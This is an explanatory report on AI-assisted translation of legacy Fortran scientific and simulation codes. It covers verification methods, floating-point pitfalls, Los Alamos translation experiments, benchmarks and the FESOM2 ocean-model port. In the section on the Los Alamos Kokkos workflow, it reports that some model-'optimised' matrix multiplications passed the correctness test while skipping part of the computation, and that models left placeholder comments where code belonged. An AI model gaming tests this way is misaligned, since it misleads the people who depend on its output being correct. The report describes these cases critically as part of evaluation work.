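# Verifying AI-translated code in high-consequence scientific and simulation software

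## What a translated simulation code must preserve

A simulation code is a program that calculates how a physical system behaves, given equations for the physics and the system's state at some moment. An ocean model, for example, divides the sea into a grid of cells, stores the temperature, salinity and current in each cell, and updates them in short time steps until it has covered a season or a century. Weather forecasts, climate projections and safety studies of nuclear reactors rely on such codes. Many of the codes are decades old, and a large share of the old ones are written in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s.

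Laboratories and research groups now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to translate simulation programs into C++, Python or newer Fortran. Translation, or porting, means rewriting a program in another language, or for other hardware, so that it computes the same thing. The hard part is keeping the computation the same. A translated ocean model can compile, run and draw plausible maps while one of its thousands of loops skips a row of cells.

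### Programs that stand in for experiments

A simulation code is high-consequence when people act on its output with little or no chance to check it against the real system first. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992 and has observed a voluntary moratorium since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Under the stockpile stewardship programme, which dates from 1993, the weapons laboratories rely on computation and on experiments that produce no nuclear yield. Their directors must still assess the safety and reliability of the stockpile every year.

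The US halt on nuclear testing is a policy that could change. President Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that testing could restart. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech from a group that campaigns against testing, still described a restart in October 2026 as a threat, not as something under way. The Congressional Research Service estimates that resuming testing would take 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision.

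Reactor accidents pose a similar problem, because nobody would break the main coolant pipe of a working power plant as a test. According to an article in the laboratory magazine Los Alamos Science, a large break in that pipe was for a long time the worst case against which regulators judged emergency cooling systems. The article describes TRAC, a code built to simulate this accident. TRAC only approximates the plant's geometry and physics, and its developers learned from small-scale experiments which phenomena they had to include. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described advanced computing as critical to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants, because human reasoning and simple theory cannot capture how a whole modern reactor system responds.

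Bad weather forecasts are easier to detect than bad climate projections, because a forecast for tomorrow can be compared with the observed weather a day later, while a projection for 2080 can't be checked within the working lives of the people who use it.

### Why so much of this is in Fortran, and why owners want it out

IBM created Fortran in 1957, and government systems for weather forecasting, climate science, medicine, genomics and nuclear security still depend on it, according to the Route Fifty news article *Can Fortran survive another 15 years?* Fortran has lasted partly because old code keeps working. WG5, the international committee that maintains the language standard, has revised it with the stated goal of protecting programmers' investment in older code, and has deleted very few features. A group with a working program from 1985 has therefore had little reason to rewrite it.

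New supercomputer hardware is now a reason to translate older simulation codes. Programmers wrote most of Los Alamos's weapons codes for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers (Gibson, 2026, *Translating knowledge*, in the laboratory's own magazine). The newest supercomputers get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very many simple calculations in parallel. GPUs need different instructions, so a CPU-only program cannot run on them. Kokkos, a C++ library, lets one source code run on CPUs and on GPUs from different makers. Fortran has nothing comparable. *An evaluation of risks associated with relying on Fortran* (Shipman and Randles, 2023), written for Los Alamos, assesses this lack of tools as a risk, along with weak GPU compilers and a shrinking supply of programmers.

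### How a code earns trust

Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulation code and validating it. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example by running a problem with a known exact solution. Validation checks whether those equations match reality, which requires measurements. A program can pass verification and still fail validation, because even a perfect solution to an equation that leaves out boiling will mispredict a reactor in which the water boils.

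Confidence in a simulation code builds slowly, through comparisons with many experiments. In one study that the NRC published, analysts assessed TRACE, a reactor safety code, against a single experiment at a test rig called the Large Scale Test Facility. The experiment reproduced a leak in the hot leg, the pipe that carries heated water away from the reactor. The area of the hole was 10% of the cross-section of the pipe that brings the water back. The comparison therefore tested the code for only one type and size of break at one rig. Even after many such comparisons, the possible accidents far outnumber the experiments. The weapons codes also depend on past tests. A US budget document for fiscal 2011, *Advanced Simulation and Computing Campaign*, describes their older baseline models as resting on underground test results and on interpolation.

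The TRACE study identifies its programs down to the patch number (TRACE V5.0 Patch 4, and an older code, RELAP5/MOD3.3 Patch 5). This precision matters because the comparison with experiment holds for the program that the analysts ran, and a changed program may give a different answer. A translation changes every line, so strictly speaking, none of the old evidence applies to the new program until somebody shows that the two compute the same thing.

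Comparing a translated code with the original program can reveal much smaller translation errors than comparing it with validation experiments. Measurements carry their own uncertainty, often several per cent, which would hide a mistake that shifts a result by half a per cent. The original program can print its answer to sixteen digits for any input, including those for which no experiment exists. Owners of safety codes may well still have to rerun the whole set of validation experiments with the new code.

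### Testing the new program against the old one

Differential testing means running the original program and its translation on the same inputs and comparing the results. The original, trusted program is called the reference code. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, and in translation work it is usually the output of the reference code. In ordinary software, test suites serve as the oracle. *SWE-bench*, a well-known benchmark for AI programmers, defines a correct change as one that passes the tests. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026), a paper about a land surface model, argues that tests are not enough for scientific translation, which needs an oracle that enforces numerical agreement with the original physical model.

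*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) treats the original Fortran as the specification, so any departure from its behaviour counts as a bug in the port. A correct port therefore reproduces any bugs in the Fortran, and agreement between the two provides no new evidence that the Fortran is right. The rule is still sensible because it separates translation from changes to the physics, which scientists can make later in a working port.

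It also provides no evidence about code that the tests never ran. Coverage is the share of the translated code that the tests run. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes a direct way to check it, file by file. The team deliberately disturbs a translated file and checks whether the benchmark result changes. If it does, the benchmark exercises that file. Only in that case does the team count it as evidence when the undisturbed file reproduces the reference value within a fixed limit. A file that no benchmark reaches is labeled "translated but not verified". (Here "verified" means agreement with the reference on a benchmark, which is narrower than verification in the engineers' sense above.) Because the probe works on whole files, a file with ten branches can pass even if the benchmark runs only one of them.

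A kernel, one computational routine or loop inside a larger program, is quick to run and easy to compare. In many scientific codes, however, a routine reads and changes data that belong to the whole program, which *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* gives as the reason individual procedures are difficult to test in isolation.

### Why two correct programs can disagree

Comparing outputs would be simple if computers did exact arithmetic. They use floating-point arithmetic, a rounded arithmetic on real numbers. The usual format for scientific work, double precision, keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Beyond roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ it can no longer represent every whole number, only the even ones, and further up the gaps widen. Now take two sums that are equal on paper, writing 1e16 for 10¹⁶:

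- (1e16 + 1) − 1e16 = 0
- (1e16 − 1e16) + 1 = 1

A program that computes (1e16 + 1) - 1e16 gets 0, because 10,000,000,000,000,001 has no double-precision representation and rounds to 1e16. A program that computes (1e16 - 1e16) + 1 gets 1, because the two large numbers cancel first. The order of operations changes the result, though neither program contains a mistake.

Translation changes a program's arithmetic in several ways that no programmer chose. The Fortran standard lets a compiler evaluate any mathematically equivalent form of an expression as long as it respects the parentheses, while the C standard gives it less freedom. Many processors can multiply and add in one step that rounds once instead of twice, and compilers differ in where they use that instruction. Library routines for exponentials and sines from different vendors can also differ in the last digit.

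Parallel summation can also change a result. To sum a long list, a GPU splits it into parts, sums each part and adds the subtotals. The true sum of the list 1e16, 1, −1e16, 1 is 2, but adding it from left to right in double precision gives 1. Splitting it into a first and a second half gives 0, because rounding removes the 1 from each half. The numbers in a real model seldom differ this much in size, and the error is usually confined to the last few digits. But on some machines the grouping depends on which part finishes first, so the same program can give slightly different answers on consecutive runs.

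A difference in the sixteenth digit stays there in many calculations, but in a chaotic system it grows. The standard toy example is a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly. On average, each step doubles a small error. One program may compute the rule as 4x(1 − x) and another as 4x − 4x², which are algebraically equal but round differently. An initial difference of about one part in 10¹⁶ takes about 53 doublings to reach the size of x, so after fifty-odd steps the two programs print unrelated numbers. The atmosphere and the ocean are chaotic in the same sense. Two runs of one weather model that differ only in a last digit will eventually show storms in different places, but their climate, meaning the averages and the typical swings around them, should be the same.

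### Four bars for agreement

Exact equality is not always possible, so translators have to decide how much agreement is enough. The published cases use four different standards.

Bit-for-bit identity requires the outputs to be equal in every binary digit. Checking it takes no judgement, and errors are easy to trace because one can step through both programs and stop at the first value that differs. Bit-for-bit identity is attainable only if the new program performs the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, which normally requires a CPU, tightly controlled compiler settings and a very literal translation. Without those conditions, a mismatch may not indicate a bug.

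A tolerance is the largest difference from the reference that still counts as agreement, say one part in ten billion. Comparing results within a tolerance is the natural choice for translations between languages or to GPUs. A very tight tolerance flags harmless rounding differences, while a loose one misses small real errors. If the test compares only one summary figure, such as the total energy, errors of opposite sign in different places can cancel. In a chaotic model, a tolerance works only for short runs, before rounding differences have had time to grow.

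For long runs of such models, the workable standard is statistical agreement, meaning that averages and variability must match but individual values may differ. Judging how close a match to expect requires a sample of runs of the reference code that differ only by tiny changes at the start. This test can miss a translation error, such as a wrong constant, if its effect is smaller than the model's natural variation.

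The last standard is an equivalence proof, a machine-checked argument that two programs give the same result for every input within stated assumptions. It doesn't require running the programs, whereas tests do and check only a sample of inputs. *ForTress* (2026), on translating Fortran into Python with language models, is an attempt to bring this kind of assurance to scientific code. The value of a proof depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that treats the variables as exact real numbers would show that the two sums with 1e16 are equal, which is true in real arithmetic, but on a computer one gives 0 and the other gives 1.

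### Three lines of Fortran

Rounding explains the innocent differences. The guilty ones often come from small conventions on which Fortran and its successors disagree. Here is a loop that computes the temperature difference between each level of the ocean and the level before it, in column k of the grid:

```
do i = 2, n
  d(i) = t(i, k) - t(i-1, k)
end do
```

Fortran by default counts array elements from 1, and a loop from 2 to n includes n. C and Python count from 0, and Python's `range(2, n)` stops at n − 1, so the correct Python loop runs over `range(1, n)`. If the bounds are copied unchanged as `range(2, n)`, the program runs without an error but never computes the second level, whose entry keeps its previous value, perhaps zero. Shifting both bounds by one, to `range(1, n-1)`, skips the last level. Starting from 0 is worse, because at the first step the program looks up element −1,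 which in Python is the last element, and so subtracts the bottom of the ocean from the top. C does not check array bounds, so a loop that runs one step too far reads whatever lies next in memory.

The index k is also easy to get wrong because it does not look like part of the loop. If its value comes from the Fortran side, it counts from 1, and unless someone subtracts 1, the new code reads the neighbouring column. The temperatures there will be reasonable, so the error may go unnoticed.

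A translation must also account for storage order, the convention a language uses to lay out a table in a computer's linear memory. Fortran stores tables column by column, while C stores them row by row, as does NumPy, Python's standard array library, by default. For example, Fortran stores a table with the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 in memory as 1 4 2 5 3 6. A C program that reads this memory row by row gets the rows 1 4 2 and 5 3 6, with only the 1 and the 6 in the right place. If each program uses its own convention throughout, the result is correct, but the C version may be slow because t(i, k) and t(i−1, k) are adjacent in memory in Fortran and a whole row apart in C. Translators often swap the two indices to recover the speed, and they must then swap them everywhere.

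Finally, the 2 in the first line encodes a boundary condition. The loop starts there because the first level is at the edge of the ocean and has no level before it. *ORB5X* (2026), which describes the port of a fusion-plasma code, reports that some boundary conditions in the original Fortran were implicit in the loop bounds and that the order of indices often carried numerical meaning. A translator who tidies up such a loop can remove physics that is not described in any comment.

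### What a coding agent does

In early translation experiments, a language model was given one routine and returned one translation. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and responds to the results over many steps. Given a Fortran routine, it can write a C++ version, compile it, fix any compiler errors, run the old and new programs side by side, find that the results differ at level 2, and go back to the loop. The agent can therefore use the differential test while writing the translation as well as to check it at the end.

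People still decide what the agent may do and which comparison counts. In the *ORB5X* work, the team gave the model each routine with its data types and neighbouring routines, asked for a conservative translation, and checked the result against the original source, unit tests and benchmarks of the full code. The model also produced an audit list of the arrays that needed shifted indices and the tests likely to expose an error, which the team found as useful as the C++ itself. The ocean-model team set stricter rules for the translation. Its agent had to port the code line by line, without simplifying or improving it, and could make only mechanical changes to array indices (starting at 0 instead of 1), storage order and the way routines share global data. Whenever the agent made a statement about a constant, it had to quote the file, the line and the value it found there. The team added this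 rule after the agent trusted a comment that gave the wrong number.

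## Los Alamos and its Fortran translation experiments

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico helps maintain the US nuclear stockpile and owns tens of millions of lines of Fortran. In 2023 the office that runs the laboratory's weapons computing, under the federal Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, wanted to know what the laboratory would risk by relying on Fortran into the late 2030s. Shipman and Randles answered with seven probability estimates, worded on the scale that US intelligence agencies use, where "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" starts at 80%.

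They judged it very likely that the laboratory would fail to staff Fortran projects with top-rate computer scientists and that Fortran would keep the laboratory's codes from using important advances in computing. They thought the codes were likely to perform poorly on GPUs but very unlikely to do so on future CPUs. They saw an even chance of each of the three remaining risks, which were too few top-rate physicists for Fortran projects, expensive maintenance, and trouble adding new physics.

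Some of the evidence came from the job site Indeed, where 1,299 US postings mentioned Fortran and 47,919 mentioned C++. Other evidence came from the laboratory's own experience. Programmers had been trying since April 2019 to move xRAGE, a Los Alamos code, to Nvidia's Fortran compiler, and four years later the code still did not build and run.

Shipman and Randles also printed reviewers' objections. One reviewer argued that the laboratory could choose computers and compilers to suit its codes, and that $10 million for a compiler vendor was "nothing compared to the costs of replacing Fortran in our code base". Another thought expensive maintenance was virtually certain, while the report gave it even odds. A developer of LFortran, a new open-source Fortran compiler, had worked with Shipman and Randles at Los Alamos. He wrote on a Fortran forum that in 2019 he had asked managers there to wait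 three years before deciding about the language, and that they agreed.

The $10 million argument holds only while a rewrite is expensive. Shipman and Randles did not consider that language models might make it cheap, though Shipman has since worked on that possibility.

### Who is rewriting the stockpile codes

By the laboratory's public account, Los Alamos scientists are rewriting the weapons codes with Kokkos to run on El Capitan, a GPU-based supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Gibson, writing in January 2026, describes the effort as recently launched. The teams had moved these codes from one supercomputer to the next for years, but the project leader for one family of codes calls this move harder than most. The teams were preparing to demonstrate three-dimensional stockpile simulations on El Capitan. AI comes up once in the article, when the director of the codes programme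 says the modernisation will make it possible to explore AI in the codes and in code development.

At Los Alamos, a team of 20 under Dan O'Malley, who works in Earth and environmental sciences, set out to demonstrate that AI can translate some of the laboratory's Fortran into C++. *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG* (Dickman, 2025), an article in a laboratory magazine, describes how the team gives an open model a piece of Fortran with a good human translation of it, then asks the model to translate new code in the same manner. O'Malley said that the model can pick up the style of different programmers this way, often from a single example. The datasets at that stage held 1,000 to 1,200 lines. Other national laboratories have also tried AI translation, including Argonne, whose tool CodeScribe dates from 2024.

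### Thousands of attempts at 344 small programs

O'Malley also co-wrote *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models without such examples. The researchers gave each model the Fortran code and a one-page prompt, and recorded its output. The weapons programme's computing budget paid for the work through a subprogramme for computer systems and software environments. Randles managed that subprogramme when he co-wrote the risk report, according to The Next Platform's *The Skills Gap for Fortran Looms Large in HPC* (2023).

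The team collected 344 complete programs that existed in both Fortran and C++. Of these, 243 came from Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same programming tasks in many languages. The other 101 came from DataRaceBench, a set of small parallel programs for testing tools that detect data races, errors that occur when two threads use the same memory without coordination.

All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A laboratory with secret code needs such models because a cloud service would receive any code sent to it. At Los Alamos, the team ran four models on its own hardware, including Mistral Large and two versions of Meta's Llama. These four had between 33 and 123 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team ran other versions of Llama, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, on a commercial cloud service.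 Because a language model can give a different answer each time, the team sent every prompt 128 times on its own machines, for a total of 44,032 attempts per model, and 25 times on the cloud.

Each translation went through up to three measurements:

- Compilation: does the C++ compiler accept the program?
- Similarity to a human version: the team computed CodeBLEU, a score that combines shared words and phrases, the similarity of the two programs' grammatical structure, and the way data flow through them.
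- Output: if the program compiled, does it print what the original Fortran program prints?

The paper shows pass rates in charts and gives no percentages in the text, only a ranking of the models. Larger models did better on all three measures. Mistral Large did best on the laboratory's hardware and the largest Llama did best on the cloud, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 close behind. The models' CodeBLEU scores were similar. Some programs compiled on every attempt and others only occasionally. Every model made errors, and Ranasinghe and colleagues concluded that translation still needs human involvement.

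### What the three scores can show

A compiler checks grammar and types, so it will accept a loop that mistakenly skips the bottom of the ocean in a simulation. A failure to compile proves that something is wrong, but the fault may be trivial. On the laboratory's hardware, most failures came from missing `#include` lines for standard libraries, which a programmer can fix in seconds. The team also used g++ 5.3.0, a compiler from 2015, while its prompt asked for modern C++ where appropriate. Some rejected programs might well have compiled on a newer version.

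CodeBLEU measures how closely a translation resembles a reference, so a translation with one wrong loop bound scores almost as high as a correct one, while a correct translation in a different style scores low. The Rosetta Code pairs make this worse because volunteers wrote the C++ programs to solve the same tasks, not necessarily to translate the Fortran. If the two programs use different algorithms, a faithful translation of the Fortran would resemble the C++ reference less than an unfaithful one.

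Output comparison is the only one of the three measures that uses the reference code as an oracle, and it is a loose check. The team split each program's output into words and numbers and rounded every number to four decimal places. This removes harmless formatting differences, such as 0.0 against 0.00000000, but it also makes 0.00001 equal to 0.00004, so a quantity that is always this small is in effect not compared.

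The team then computed a Jaro-Winkler score, a measure that statisticians developed for matching names in census records. Suppose the two outputs have a and b items, m of which match, and let t be half the number of matched items that are out of order. The score starts from

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

and in its usual form adds 0.1 × ℓ × (1 − J), where ℓ is the number of matching items at the very start, up to four. A program that prints 100 numbers and gets one of them wrong has m = 99 and t = 0, so J is 0.9933 and the final score 0.996. The size of the error does not matter. A wrong last digit and a wrong factor of a million cost the same 0.004. For ranking models this is a reasonable summary, but a score of 0.996 can't tell the owner of a simulation code whether the program is usable.

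Another limit is that the output scores cover only programs that compiled, so a model's score does not drop when its translations of hard programs fail to compile. DataRaceBench also includes programs with deliberate races, whose output may change from run to run. When it does, a mismatch would not show a translation error.

### Objections from Fortran programmers

Readers on the Fortran community's online forum were sceptical of the laboratory's article and the study, which they discussed in a thread titled *Scientists are using artificial intelligence and large language models*. One participant argued that the study underestimates the technique because it skips the obvious step of letting the model repair code that fails to compile. Ranasinghe and colleagues had partly answered this in their limitations. They had begun feeding the compiler's messages back to the model and found that more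 programs compiled, but left the results for a later study. Imai, Kawai and colleagues, at Tohoku University in Japan, also tried retranslating after a compile error. They used a stricter measure, the share of translations that reproduce the original's results, and found the task difficult even for the latest model they tested.

The objection is right about the compile rates but matters less for correctness, because editing a program until it compiles does not test its numerical results.

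Other participants asked why anyone needs a language model for this, since rule-based translators have existed for decades. The best known is f2c, a free program that converts Fortran into C. One participant in the thread recalled that many Unix users once compiled their Fortran by passing it through f2c and then through a C compiler. Another called the language model a downgrade from such tools and objected to adding randomness to a conversion.

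Ranasinghe and colleagues reply that the output of rule-based tools is hard to read and needs manual work on memory management. Unreadable C does no harm if people keep editing the Fortran and the C is only an intermediate step in compilation. But a laboratory that can't hire Fortran programmers wants to retire the Fortran, and people then have to maintain the translated code.

The complaint about randomness is weaker than it looks, because once a team has picked a translation, that program is fixed and testable like any other. Rules do have a real advantage, though. Once someone has checked a rule, it holds for every loop it touches, whereas a model may translate the hundredth loop differently from the first. (The *ForTress* project tries to get both, with machine-checked proofs for the rules of a translator.)

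A third complaint in the thread is that even a correct translation loses information. Fortran programmers can mark a procedure as `pure`, which means it has no side effects, and the compiler enforces this. C++ has no direct equivalent, so the next programmer must read the whole procedure to learn whether it has side effects. Comparing outputs cannot detect this loss because the numbers are the same. Several participants would rather use language models to turn old Fortran into modern Fortran, and some already do. They report good results on small routines, but worse answers as the conversation grows longer.

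### From Fortran kernels to Kokkos without a human

Shipman is a co-author of a later Los Alamos project that makes repair its central step. Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, built a workflow of coding agents that takes a Fortran kernel and delivers Kokkos code for GPUs with nobody intervening. They published a much extended revision in October 2026. Each agent is a language model with one job, and the work passes between them in a fixed order:

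1. A translator writes a complete Kokkos program from the Fortran. A validator checks that the answer contains only C++, and a fixer cleans it up if necessary.
2. A build agent compiles the program. If that fails, one agent condenses the error log into at most 20 lines and another edits the code.
3. A run agent executes the program on a GPU, with the same arrangement for crashes.
4. A tester compares the results with those of the Fortran. If they differ, a fixer receives both programs and tries to correct the logic.
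5. An optimiser reads measurements of where the program spends its time and rewrites it to run faster. The new version goes through compilation, execution and testing again, for five rounds.

The workflow allows at most ten repairs of each kind per version. The team also had to add instructions to the translator's prompt after repeated failures. Models had left placeholder comments where the main computation belonged and omitted the command that makes the program wait for the GPU to finish. Without that command, the program may print or time results before they are complete.

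The tests used six kernels of 129 to 256 lines. Four came from a NASA benchmark suite and one was a standard matrix multiplication. The sixth, biharmonic, came from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, and was spread over two files. Each of four models attempted each kernel five times, for a total of 120 runs.

| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a correct first version | Runs that completed all five optimisation rounds |
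|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| o4-mini-high | closed | 28 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

The climate kernel was the hardest. GPT-5 translated it correctly in all five runs, o4-mini-high in three, Qwen in two and gpt-oss in one. Of the two closed models, GPT-5 cost a little over two dollars on its most expensive kernel, a Fourier transform, and o4-mini-high cost less than one dollar on every kernel. These figures include only model fees, not GPU time or the work of building the workflow.

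*From Legacy to Portable* (2025), the team's two-page conference summary, reported that the optimisation rounds consistently improved performance. The team changed this conclusion after doing five runs per kernel, which showed that the gains depended on the kernel. On biharmonic, the fastest version GPT-5 produced was often its first.

### How the workflow decided that a kernel was correct

The tester adds a few lines to the Kokkos program that write the kernel's result array to a file. It then runs the Fortran and Kokkos versions on the same inputs, at several problem sizes, and accepts the translation if the results differ by no more than a tolerance, which the article does not give. Most translation projects do differential testing this way. It is far stricter than the earlier study's comparison of printed text, because it checks the computed array and gives no partial credit.

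The test was weakest on one of the NASA kernels, which generates pseudo-random numbers and computes statistics from them. The team checked only that the output was not zero and did not compare it with the Fortran results. A comparison would have required both programs to draw the same numbers, which does not happen automatically when a GPU draws them in parallel. Because a wrong formula can also pass a non-zero check, "correct" in the table means less for this kernel, which accounts for five of each model's 30 runs. Even so, gpt-oss failed all five because it never produced a working program that was accepted as a first version.

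Biharmonic had a related problem. The original and the translation filled their arrays with random numbers in different orders, so the two programs started from different inputs. The team solved this by making each starting value depend only on its position in the array, so that any remaining difference in the output came from the computation.

Most repairs were for compile errors, and once a version compiled and ran, it usually passed the comparison on the first attempt. This may be because a model that can write working Kokkos seldom gets the arithmetic of a short kernel wrong, or because the kernels were easy in a way that real codes are not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen public versions of the kernels in training.

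They also found that a few of Qwen's "optimised" matrix multiplications passed the test by staying within the tolerance, although they computed less than the full kernel. The team noticed because the reported speeds were higher than the GPU can physically reach, and it excluded those versions. That filter catches only extreme cases, since a program can skip some work and still report a possible speed. The underlying weakness is that the test used the same inputs every time. Gupta and colleagues name random inputs as the next step, which would let the comparison expose such programs.

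The Los Alamos researchers claim feasibility only for kernels. A production code has data shared across the whole program, input and output files, and communication between thousands of processors, and the six kernels test none of these. Other groups have since gone further. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports a port to Kokkos of the core and seven physics packages of NICAM, a production atmosphere model, in which the agent worked inside the application with all its shared data.

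### Scores since then

The models in the first Los Alamos study date from 2024, and newer ones have made its rankings obsolete. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* reported stronger abilities in COBOL, Fortran and other languages with little training material. The company based this on two tests, one in which a model builds a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and another in which it translates COBOL programs into a modern language without changing their behaviour. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Can Give the Financial Sector a Coding Makeover* that GPT-6 scored about 87% on the database test and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to 100% on the COBOL test.

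Neither test involves migrating Fortran, and the impressive COBOL result carries over only in part. A banking program adds decimal amounts under fixed rounding rules, so testers can require the migrated program to give exactly the same answer. For a floating-point simulation, someone must first decide how much difference is acceptable, and a language model's score on COBOL doesn't help with that decision.

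Progress on COBOL has nevertheless been quick. Factory, which sells coding agents, found in its *Legacy Bench* benchmark that models such as GPT-5.3-Codex rarely succeeded at COBOL migration. Migration nearly always worked in other tests, but the tests differ, so the gap reflects easier tasks as well as better models. Factory also found that agents translate Fortran into C++ far more successfully than they write new Fortran, because reading Fortran is not the hard part.

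That finding helps interpret the results from CERFACS, a research centre for scientific computing in Toulouse, France. In *LLMs Evaluation for Fortran HPC Code Generation and Translation*, Marzlin, Ghenai and Dauptain (2026) gave 45 models a single attempt at each of 164 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 60.4%, and the best open-weight models solved 41.5%. Llama 3.3, one of the stronger models in the Los Alamos study, solved 31.7%. Because all the tasks require writing new Fortran, these figures probably understate how well the same models translate Fortran into other languages.

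The 13 translation tasks in the CERFACS evaluation stay within Fortran and replace OpenACC annotations, which tell a compiler which loops to run on a GPU, with OpenMP ones. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved all 13, though open-weight models on average solved only 28.7%. Marzlin and colleagues also computed an overall score that gives 50% of the credit for compiling, 30% for running, and 20% for a correct answer. A program that runs and prints the wrong number therefore gets 80% of the credit. This makes the score a poor guide for anyone who will rely on the output, though it may suit a student who will fix the program by hand.

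For migration between languages in general, Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) reported a top score of 69.83% in late October 2026, on a version of its benchmark that has since been replaced. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored within about two points of one another. The gap between this result and OpenAI's near-100% shows how much a score depends on the choice of programs and tests. When models score higher, getting a good translation takes fewer attempts, but the owner of a particular code cannot tell from a score whether its translation is good.

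### The classified side

In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, were to share the machine, and Los Alamos planned to move it to a classified network. This gives the weapons programme a way to use closed models without sending code to a company's servers. Los Alamos's published translation experiments used public test programs and kernels.

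As of early December 2026, no weapons laboratory has publicly described an AI translation of a production weapons code, though classified work of this kind could exist. Even for the kernel experiments, export-control rules kept Gupta and colleagues from releasing the software that coordinates their agents, but they published the prompts and the translated programs.

In 2026, security researchers reported on fast16, malware aimed at engineering simulation software. Translation teams design their comparison tests to catch accidental errors, not deliberate tampering.

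## FESOM2: an ocean model moved from Fortran to C++

The kernels in the Los Alamos experiments had at most 256 lines each and ran outside any larger program. Ocean modellers at the Alfred Wegener Institute, a polar and marine research centre in Bremerhaven, Germany, attempted a much larger translation. They directed a coding agent as it translated the core of FESOM2, their ocean and sea-ice model, from Fortran into C and then into C++ with Kokkos. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*, which appeared in June 2026, is unusually open about what went wrong.

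FESOM2 covers the globe with a mesh of triangles, which can be small where detail matters, such as in a narrow strait, and large in the open ocean. It stores temperature and salinity at the corners of the triangles (vertices) and currents at their centres. This arrangement repeatedly confused the agent, perhaps because most ocean models use rectangular grids. The full program has about 269,000 lines of Fortran and many options. The team picked one configuration, close to the standard setup for international comparisons of ocean models, and ported the 109 files it uses, about 74,000 lines. The C version has about 20,000 lines and the Kokkos version about 31,000.

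In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) recalls that some groups began translations to C++ that took years and cost millions of dollars, while most never started because of the time and expense. The FESOM2 team saved changes to the C port on ten days and to the Kokkos port on seven, but did not report how many hours its experts spent.

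The agent was Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It edited files without waiting for approval of each change, while the modellers set the strategy, reviewed plans and changes, and caught subtle errors in the physics. The agent's built-in memory could not carry the state of the project across the many sessions the work took, so the team had it keep a plan, a list of past mistakes with their fixes, and a handoff note in ordinary files. It read these files at the start of each session.

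### The attempt that failed

An earlier attempt by Nikolay Koldunov, the first author, to port FESOM2 failed because small "improvements" to the code accumulated. The port used a linear approximation for how strongly temperature and salinity change the density of seawater, which made the depth of the well-mixed surface layer wrong. In the vertical mixing scheme, a formula that replaced a lookup table gave values of the wrong size. Another routine divided by a volume ratio where the Fortran multiplies by an area ratio, and the outline of the mesh began to show in the simulated water properties. Each error produced plausible output and took weeks to track down.

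This failure led the team to adopt its literal-translation rule, which permits only mechanical changes. The rule also makes the port easier to debug. The Fortran runs stably at the institute's production time step, so if the port drifts or blows up, the problem is in the port rather than the physics.

The team did not follow the rule everywhere. It deliberately redesigned the output routines, and the early C port used simplified stand-ins for two pieces of physics. One was a cruder scheme for carrying heat and salt sideways, which blurred sharp fronts and caused errors in salinity at river mouths and in temperature along the equator. The other put all the sunlight into the top layer, which made the surface too warm and the water below too cold. Comparing the port with the Fortran showed that the stand-ins caused these errors, and the agent then ported the original routines.

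### Why the port went through C

A direct translation from Fortran to GPU code can mix errors in the arithmetic with errors in how the work is divided among threads. To address these separately, the team had the agent first write a single-threaded C version and then port it to Kokkos.

The step from C to C++ is small. C++ rejects a kind of automatic pointer conversion that C allows, so a script inserted explicit conversions at 305 places. The roughly forty source files then compiled as C++ and gave results bit-for-bit identical to the C version's. The agent could then rewrite one kernel at a time in Kokkos while the rest of the model kept running, with the C code in the same program as a reference.

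Writing the C version also meant deciding which code to translate. In FESOM2, compile-time switches, a settings file and defaults in the source determine which code runs and with which values. The agent tended to follow branches that looked right but were switched off, or to copy defaults that the settings file overrides. The C version contains only the chosen configuration, so the agent does not have to work out again which code and values apply during the GPU work. The team says it also chose C because language models were trained on far more C than Fortran and handle it better.

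This approach requires someone to build, document and maintain a third version of the model. The team acknowledges that a direct translation would be more attractive if it could be made equally reliable.

### Building the C version

The agent started on a small global mesh with 3,140 surface points, on which a thousand time steps take less than a minute. The first acceptance tests came from basic physics and needed no reference code. An ocean at rest had to stay at rest, and a bump in the sea surface had to spread as a wave at the expected speed. The routines that read real weather data did not exist yet, so the agent drove the model with a simple artificial wind, easterly in the tropics and westerly at middle latitudes.

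The realistic ocean floor, parallel computing, sea ice and the effect of small eddies followed in that order. Each new piece of physics could be switched off, and the model then had to reproduce the previous version's output byte for byte. This confirmed that the new code had no effect when disabled.

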